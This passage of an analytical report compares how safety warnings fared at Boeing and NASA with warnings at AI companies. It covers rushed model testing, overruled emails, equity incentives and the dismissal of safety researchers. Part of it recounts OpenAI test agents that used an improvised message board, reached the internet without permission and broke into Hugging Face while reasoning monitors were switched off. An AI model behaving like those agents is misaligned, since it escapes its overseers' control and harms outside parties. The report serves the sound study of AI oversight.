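Separating certifying staff from designers had also made some employees on both sides hesitant to discuss whether a design met the rules, in case a heated conversation counted as interference. The panel's answer was to make clear that certifying staff may advise and mentor designers as long as nobody pushes the certifying staff towards a decision. An AI company that isolated its evaluators completely could lose the early, informal conversations in which a researcher learns that a safeguard is weak and fixes it.

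The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four of the recommendations were for Boeing alone.

### A missing record and a delivery date

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. Workers had opened the plug during a repair and made no record of it, so no inspector knew to check that they had closed it properly.

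The board blamed Boeing for inadequately training, guiding and overseeing its factory workers. It also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with the same record-keeping process. The main problem was that nobody recognised the danger in time, and protection from retaliation would not have produced the missing record. But in 2018 Pierson had complained about departures from the proper process at the same factory, so the general weakness was not new.

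A case of undue pressure from the same period is much closer to the evaluator's position. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee outside the certifying unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. By then, Boeing had spent more than four years on its reforms.

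That month the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some of its own aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. In October the agency raised its limit on MAX production from 38 to 42 a month. Returning some of the certification work to Boeing may free inspectors to watch the factory, but it also gives more decisions to people whose employer has a delivery target.

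### The night before Challenger

Most of the concerns about MCAS were raised as questions. By contrast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, gave NASA a written recommendation on 27 January 1986 not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rockets' joints relied on rubber seals called O-rings. The night would be well below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff seals would let hot gas escape. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight.

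The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the disaster, described the conference call in its 1986 report. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, sharply challenged Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. One said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour, during which the engineers repeated their objections. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

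Two levels of NASA management above Marshall made the final decision. The commission found that these officials did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still opposed it, and that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. By the time Thiokol's advice reached them, it had changed to a recommendation to launch, so they did not overrule a warning.

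The engineers had all spoken up. The pressure fell on Thiokol's managers, who, the commission concluded, reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. Marshall's promise not to launch against Thiokol's advice may have increased that pressure, because it meant Marshall could launch only if Thiokol changed its mind. Several engineers also felt that they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe.

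The engineers were right, but their case that night looked weaker than it was. Managers questioned the link between cold and seal damage, citing damage on one of the warmest flights. The commission pointed out that nobody had plotted the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights with seals at 66 degrees or warmer, and on all four with seals at 63 degrees or colder. A better chart, prepared before the call, might have done more to protect the engineers' recommendation than any promise made to them.

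In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept seal damage as normal, and that the managers had followed the rules rather than knowingly risked lives. If she is right, the rules were a large part of the problem, because they allowed Marshall to treat the dispute as settled and not mention it to anyone higher up. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for taking dissent to a higher level.

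### What carries over to AI companies

AI safety evaluators share the certifying engineers' main difficulty: they work for the company that wants the approval, and its managers have often set the launch date before the tests are finished. A certifying engineer decides on the government's behalf, and Boeing breaks the law if it interferes, whereas an evaluator's finding that a model is unsafe to release is backed by at most the company's own safety framework. Evaluators also have fewer settled standards to point to. An engineer can show that a pilot took ten seconds to respond when the design assumed four, but there is no equally accepted limit on how much a model may help someone build a weapon.

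AI companies mostly face no regulator that can refuse to certify their systems. For Boeing, getting the FAA's approval was a real obstacle, which is why employees were so careful about how they described MCAS.

The MAX case also shows the limits of a regulator's power to refuse certification, because the FAA had that power and certified the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee reports that the FAA didn't get a complete picture of MCAS until after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A regulator's staff can also face pressure from above to soften bad news. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety questions, and in a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 34 per cent gave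 fear of retribution as one reason why employees don't report safety issues.

An AI regulator would need the evaluators' findings as well as the power to act on them. At least four people at Boeing could have told the FAA about the 10-second test, but each would have had to volunteer it. A rule requiring evaluators to send certain results outside the company, such as any score above the safety limit, would remove that choice. Managers would also find it harder to hold a report against someone who was required to make it. Such a rule would work best for test results. It would probably not have covered the engineer who asked in 2015 whether one sensor was enough, because there was no test result to report at that stage.

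## Launch deadlines and overruled warnings at AI companies

No public inquiry has yet traced a safety warning through an AI company the way Congress traced the concerns about MCAS through Boeing. The record consists of leaks to newspapers, testimony in a lawsuit and a Senate hearing, and the companies' accounts of their own mistakes. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which may have handled warnings worse than its rivals. Outsiders also know more about OpenAI because its executives have testified under oath and it has published a detailed timeline of its worst incident.

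### One week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, although employees complained. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Post spoke to three people familiar with the testing, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

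OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

The leaders kept the launch date despite staff complaints that there was too little time for testing. Nobody has alleged that the tests found a danger or that a manager reworded a result, and the staff who complained expected the model to pass. Overruling them about how long to look for problems is less serious than suppressing a red status.

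The preparedness team had expected this pressure. In April it agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan probably helped the evaluators more than a promise of protection would have, because a red would have meant launching a somewhat weaker product on the same day instead of cancelling an event the whole company had been looking forward to. In the decision rule, the plan lowers *c*, the cost of sending a red. Any company with a tested older version could copy it.

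The plan gave no one extra time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results. Testing late therefore also makes someone more senior less likely to notice a mistake.

Two people who left OpenAI that year criticized the rush to release products more generally. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had worked close to the problem, but they had also left unhappy, and neither publicly cited a specific test result that the company had ignored.

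### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to evaluate new models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some of those testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. Evaluators with a week to test such a model would miss those capabilities and report in good faith that it was safe to release. A deadline can therefore reduce the number of warnings even when no one discourages them.

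OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency claim is plausible, because GPT-4's testers were still working out what to look for and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But automated tests mostly cover dangers somebody has already thought of. If the discoveries that took two months came from people exploring the model freely, automation would not replace that work, and the Financial Times article does not make clear whether they did.

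The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were basically the same. Both claims could be true of most releases, but an evaluator who signs a report on an earlier version is relying on colleagues' judgement that nothing important has changed since.

### Two warnings by email

The clearest overruled warning comes from 2026. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Months later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives had told the employees the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models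 could be released on time. The reporters had seen the messages. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards in response.

The warning reached executives who had the power to act, and nobody seems to have softened it along the way. The executives decided against acting and told the employees that the schedule was the reason, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored the employees. An anonymous reporting channel would not have helped these two employees, who had already put their names to the warning.

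*美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer account of the same investigation on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes any report or concern about security seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it was improving its practices, recognised that it needed to move faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply as reported there, he does not dispute the emails.

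OpenAI's own findings suggest that the two employees had identified a real weakness. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had software for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the breach. If the current version had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The public does not know whether the employees' emails were about those evaluations, so it is not clear that they predicted the breach.

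The newspaper did not name the employees or publish the messages in full. The employees may have asked for a halt or only for better monitoring, and the executives may have had a technical reason they did not write down. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many daily security decisions, but that does not establish which executives answered the emails.

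The two were not the only people to raise concerns. Employees said that colleagues had been asking about weak monitoring and possible flaws in the company's software for months, and that OpenAI either disregarded them or acted too slowly. Outside researchers complained of similar treatment:

- **Hacktron**, a security firm, told OpenAI in July 2026 that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI first questioned its methods, and Stuckey wrote scornfully about the lengths to which the researchers had gone. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.
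- **The Objective-See Foundation**, a nonprofit, reported a flaw in September that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report sat in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded promptly.

These researchers had no bonus or promotion at OpenAI to lose, and they did report problems, but they struggled to get an answer. At least some of OpenAI's trouble therefore lay with the people receiving the warnings, who may have been defensive or overloaded. As at Commonwealth Bank, making it safer to speak up would achieve little if nobody had time to deal with the warnings.

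### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published more about the weeks before the breach than most companies would. The following timeline covers what its staff knew and decided while testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
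| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident. It closed the weaknesses it knew about, and evaluations later resumed |
| 17 July | The company asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face. They began stopping the evaluations |

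Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports the June decision, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports the approach to Hugging Face.

The May observation is the hardest to classify. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. The team that saw the message board in May may not have told anyone, which would make this an unsent warning. It may have told someone who left the detail out of a later report, or it may not have thought the matter important. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early signs but has not explained how far this one was passed on.

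On 27 June the on-call staff received a warning and made a decision. If they understood the danger and carried on, they overruled the warning. OpenAI says nobody yet grasped the wider implications, which would mean that nobody recognised the danger. This explanation is more forgiving to the company, and the message of 17 July gives it some support, because a company that knew its own agents were responsible would be unlikely to have contacted the victim as a worried customer.

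Nothing published so far shows that the on-call staff were under pressure to keep the evaluation running. They may have been, since stopping it would have interrupted other people's work because of one alert. But they may also have seen dozens of alerts that month and rightly dismissed nearly all of them. Without knowing how many alerts there were, an outsider cannot judge whether this one should have stood out.

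OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which describes only a missed opportunity. It admitted fault in its shorter public account, where it wrote that they "should have". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes a stronger claim than either account. An earlier response might not have prevented the breach, because the security team did respond on 5 July and the agents were back on the internet within days. Only stopping the evaluations altogether would have been certain to work, and the staff on duty in June had considered that and decided against it.

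WIRED's reporters, in an article copied by Fast Feed, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why the alert came a day after the outage. They also quoted Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy, who asked why OpenAI was not watching the tests closely once it had signs of an attack. An OpenAI spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight and said its continuing work would improve coordination. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run.

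### What OpenAI's directors heard

Evidence of what OpenAI's board was told comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in spring 2026, former executives and directors described what the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told them in 2022 and 2023.

Murati, OpenAI's former CTO, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. According to a Verge report copied by techyes, Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general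 counsel. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, also testified that Altman had been wrong about the lawyers' view and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms.

When a company skips a review, the reviewers have no chance to find a problem, so they have no warning to withhold or soften. In this case Murati asked the lawyer, which was easy for a chief technology officer to do. An evaluator told by the chief executive that a review was unnecessary might not have felt able to ask.

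The directors' more basic complaint was that they did not always know a product was coming, which meant they could not ask to see its test results. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board, said it had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. The directors also objected that GPT-4 was released in India before the safety board had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

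McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy. Asked whether he had always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

Several of these witnesses had reasons to be critical. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Musk owns a rival AI company. Murati now runs another competitor, but her testimony is harder to discount because she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She also called her criticism "completely management related", so she was not claiming that safety findings had been suppressed.

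David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said a board could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model later turned out to be safe. He was paid $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, so Musk's defeat does not show who was right about the safety review.

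This testimony shows that directors did not get information and that, by one account, an executive received false information about a review. None of it shows an executive changing a safety finding before the directors saw it. Most of the board's members have since been replaced.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The most direct allegation that a large AI developer rewrote research concerns virtual reality, not AI models. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the company's research on children who used its headsets. They were among a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. The group alleged that Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Facebook's internal studies in 2021.

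In one of the documents, a presentation described by The Washington Post, lawyers suggested that researchers involve them in sensitive studies so that legal privilege would protect the communications from disclosure. They also suggested describing findings less specifically and avoiding terms such as "illegal". Sattizahn said that a manager had once told him to delete a recording in which a German teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

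Meta said that its critics had picked out a few documents to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

Some of that defence is reasonable. Researchers are seldom qualified to decide what is illegal, and a lawyer at almost any company would advise them not to guess in writing. The privacy rule could also explain deleting the recording. It explains less well why the written notes had to be deleted too, as Sattizahn alleged, since the company could have kept an anonymous note that a participant had described such an approach.

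If the allegations are accurate, this kind of softening is especially hard to undo. When a manager changes a red rating to amber, the earlier draft still exists, but a researcher who has learned which words the lawyers dislike will write the vague version first, leaving no stronger draft for an investigator to find. Meta's lawyers were also apparently worried about leaks and lawsuits rather than a launch deadline. Similarly, the risk officer at Wells Fargo preferred to brief a committee orally because regulators would read her slides. AI companies that are now receiving subpoenas have the same reason to be careful about what their evaluators write down.

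### Astra and the pauses

OpenAI has also slowed or paused work in response to warnings. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was also pausing some model work. It later said that the pause covered part of the training of its latest models, that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold, and that the work had come at significant cost.

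OpenAI acted because its staff could not show that Astra was below the threshold, whereas the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's approach makes it much easier to report that a system is not safe to release, because an evaluator only needs to report being uncertain.

In September the new safeguards failed to keep the latest model off the internet, and a review found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI then announced that it would pause training of its most advanced models and fully review their abnormal behaviour. On 28 September it also announced that it was holding back a version called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety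 systems, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions are strong evidence that a frontier company will not always ship on time. OpenAI delayed a flagship product at an awkward moment, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also did so without a matching delay from its main rival, Anthropic, which had said days before the August pause that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Toner, who had told a court about OpenAI's secrecy three months earlier, called the pause a positive sign.

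But the warnings succeeded after the company had suffered a public disaster. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but he also thought more of its researchers would have left without a pause. By then, OpenAI could have lost staff and public trust and faced legal trouble if it had ignored a red. Commonwealth Bank's board likewise cut executives' bonuses to zero only after the bank's failings became public.

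OpenAI's executives may have learned from the breach, or the risks in August may simply have been more serious than those in the spring emails. Either would be to their credit. Their response to a red rating in a year without a major incident will be a better test.

The public record is a poor guide to how often warnings succeed or fail. OpenAI announces its pauses, but the emails became public only through a leak. Successful warnings may also go unreported, for example if an evaluator persuaded a company to fix a model a month before launch.

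### Documents that could show a motive

Of the four pressures on evaluators, only the deadline has much direct support in these cases. Executives cited it in their reply to the two employees, and it determined how long GPT-4o's testers had. No public document shows that anyone at an AI company withheld or overruled a warning to protect a bonus or the value of their shares. For each case, a fairly ordinary internal record could show much more:

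| Case | What most likely happened to the warning | Record that would help to explain why |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Overruled, as a complaint about time | Messages about the launch date and any request to move it |
| Shorter test periods, 2025 | Possibly unrecognised | Test plans marked with what testers dropped |
| Emails to executives, 2026 | Overruled | The full exchange, with any estimate of the delay that monitoring would cause |
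| Observation in late May | Unsent, softened or unrecognised | The team's messages in the following days |
| Alert of 27 June | Probably unrecognised | The on-call log and the instructions for stopping a run |
| GPT-4 Turbo review | Possible danger unrecognised, if the review was skipped | The lawyers' advice to Altman |
| Meta's research | Softened or deleted, if the testimony is right | Drafts from before and after the lawyers' edits |
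| Astra, 2026 | Reached the decision-makers, who acted on it | Minutes showing what else they considered |

Even a complete set of emails would mostly record the reasons people were willing to write down, and few executives would write that they were keeping a launch date to protect the value of their shares. To show that pay influenced these decisions, an investigator would need to know what each decision-maker stood to gain from the launch and compare many decisions.

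Suppose a company's evaluators drafted 40 reports over several years finding that a system was not safe to release, half of them in the last week before a launch. If managers downgraded 12 of the 20 late reports but only four of the 20 early ones, deadline pressure would be a likely explanation. However, hurried tests are also more likely to be faulty, and managers would be right to downgrade reports based on faulty tests. An investigator would have to read the reasons given for each change. If the managers with the most to gain from a launch also made most of the unexplained changes, that would be evidence that pay influenced their decisions.

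OpenAI has not published records of this kind. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the company's technical report, objects that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. That reasoning would show whether an on-call engineer misunderstood an alert or was afraid to stop the run.

Leaks are an unreliable substitute, and they may become rarer now that OpenAI has dismissed several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* covers the company's defense of the October 2026 dismissals. The state investigations are more promising because an attorney general can demand the on-call log for 27 June and the executives' full reply to the two employees. Both records should still exist, since the states have sent preservation requests.

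## Equity, dismissals and resignations among AI safety staff

Staff at frontier AI companies usually receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or options to buy them. A safety evaluator who owns equity can therefore lose money when a launch is delayed, even if no bonus depends on the date.

### What a delay costs an evaluator who owns shares

At American technology companies, a grant of shares typically vests over four years, meaning the employee earns it in instalments. Often nothing vests during the first year. Employees who leave normally keep the shares that have vested and forfeit the rest.

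While an AI company is private, its employees cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange. They have to wait until the company lists, or until it lets investors buy shares from staff at an agreed price. After a listing, they usually have to wait again, often for about six months. A successful launch can raise the price they eventually get, and a long delay to the launch could postpone the sale.

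Suppose an evaluator has 4,000 shares worth $500 each, of which 3,000 have vested. Holding a release would lower the share price by 2 per cent, which would cost the evaluator $40,000. The evaluator also sees a one-in-four chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, and the company releases it, the price will fall by 20 per cent when the danger comes to light. Releasing the model therefore has an expected cost of 5 per cent of the value of any shares the evaluator still owns at that point.

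| Shares the evaluator still owns when the danger comes to light | Expected loss if the company releases the model | Loss if it holds the release |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 1,000, after selling every vested share | $25,000 | $40,000 |

An evaluator who keeps all their shares has a financial reason to report the danger. The incentive reverses if they can sell most of them before the harm appears. The share price also reflects only harm that affects the company. If someone uses the model in an attack and nobody traces the attack to it, the price may not fall, in which case even a long-term shareholder gains from the release.

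Vesting also makes dismissal more expensive. If fired, this evaluator would forfeit 1,000 unvested shares, worth $500,000. An 8 per cent chance of being fired therefore costs as much on average as the 2 per cent fall in price. On these numbers, a fairly small risk of retaliation gives the evaluator as much financial reason to stay silent as the launch does.

Selling shares can also make staff less afraid to report problems. An evaluator who has sold a million dollars of shares can afford to lose the job, and may be more willing to report that a system is not safe to release than a colleague whose savings are all in unsold shares.

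### Two companies preparing to list

The sums involved are growing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic could be worth almost $2 trillion when it listed. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, though its listing had slipped towards 2027. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, a delayed release that lowered the share price by 2 per cent would cost its shareholders $40 billion. An evaluator might lose only $40,000 of that, but many colleagues would also lose money, and they might know whose report had caused the delay.

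Anthropic applied to list on the Nasdaq exchange in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. A company must file this prospectus with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic left the share price blank, and some existing shareholders will sell alongside the company. A reposted news article, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, reports that some employees had already sold part of their holdings privately to investors.

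Anthropic will also issue Class E shares to employees other than its co-founders. These shares carry votes on a few matters and no economic rights, but they affect who controls the company. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that receives the company's risk reports.

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, whereas employees who own ordinary shares have a financial stake in the company. But employees also know the models better than most outsiders could, and they might refuse to help the founders overrule a trustee who was right about a danger. It is hard to predict whether their votes would weaken the Trust or support it.

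Once a company is publicly traded, a red status on its main product could also move the share price. That gives the company a new and legitimate reason to limit who sees the report, which leaves fewer people who would notice if somebody softened it.

### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and its terms allowed it to cancel vested equity. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Altman had to backtrack on a policy that threatened the stock options of people who did not cooperate.

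For the evaluator in the example, losing the vested shares would cost $1.5 million, three times as much as an ordinary dismissal. The threat also applied to former employees, who otherwise had little to fear from the company. It did not directly punish anyone for sending a red inside the company, but managers have more reason to take a warning seriously if they know an evaluator they ignore can resign and talk about it.

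In June 2024 a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous.

By August, Altman had announced that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity. That month Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman about a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley was concerned that the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators.

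### Three dismissals in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face breach. As part of that investigation, OpenAI let two outside groups examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

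A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Two of them had worked on monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

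The letter and the researchers' posts on X give these accounts:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company reportedly gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Investigated why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
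| Wang | Helped lead the safety case programme | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |

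Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he received no details of what he had done wrong and nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and believed OpenAI had fired the three employees for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

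They also denied leaking information for a September article about Astra in The Information, a technology news site. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and on 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News. It also said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

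OpenAI told NPR that the three fired safety team members had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But it did not disclose the specific violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

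A further detail appeared later in October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. The deleted messages could have contained company secrets, or they could have been innocent, because many people who work on security delete messages as a habit. Nobody can now read the chats to check, which is a reason for employers to forbid disappearing messages at work and for employees to avoid them.

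The reported phone checks do not fully match what the researchers say they heard. Korbak remembers a complaint about METR, and Wang remembers one about email. OpenAI may have had several reasons, or its managers may have explained the decision badly. The researchers have given far more detail than OpenAI, which may be withholding its own for legal reasons or to protect the information in question. Wang's explanation would be the easiest to check, since the IT department should have records of her requests.

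None of these accounts describes anyone losing a job for reporting that a model was unsafe to release. Two of the three reported reasons for the dismissals concern contact with people outside the company. However, two of the researchers had been investigating a failure that embarrassed their employer.

### Recommendations and questions from Congress

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They also asked it to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. In the memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Since both sides agree on these steps, outsiders can judge OpenAI partly by how much access METR and others get.

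On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, and they requested answers by 13 November.

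OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. A congressional committee can compel one with a subpoena, but lawmakers writing on their own cannot. In September, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested. His October letter added that those answers had not mentioned the two employees who had emailed executives about poor monitoring.

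The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information. A promise without exceptions could protect someone who sent a rival the design of a new model and called it a safety warning, so a workable version would have to define what staff may share and with whom.

### Secrets the company has to protect

In the same month, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. According to a court filing, he had used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He has pleaded not guilty, 凤凰网 reported in November. The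 arrest cannot explain the three dismissals, which came before it, but it shows why an AI company might investigate its own staff.

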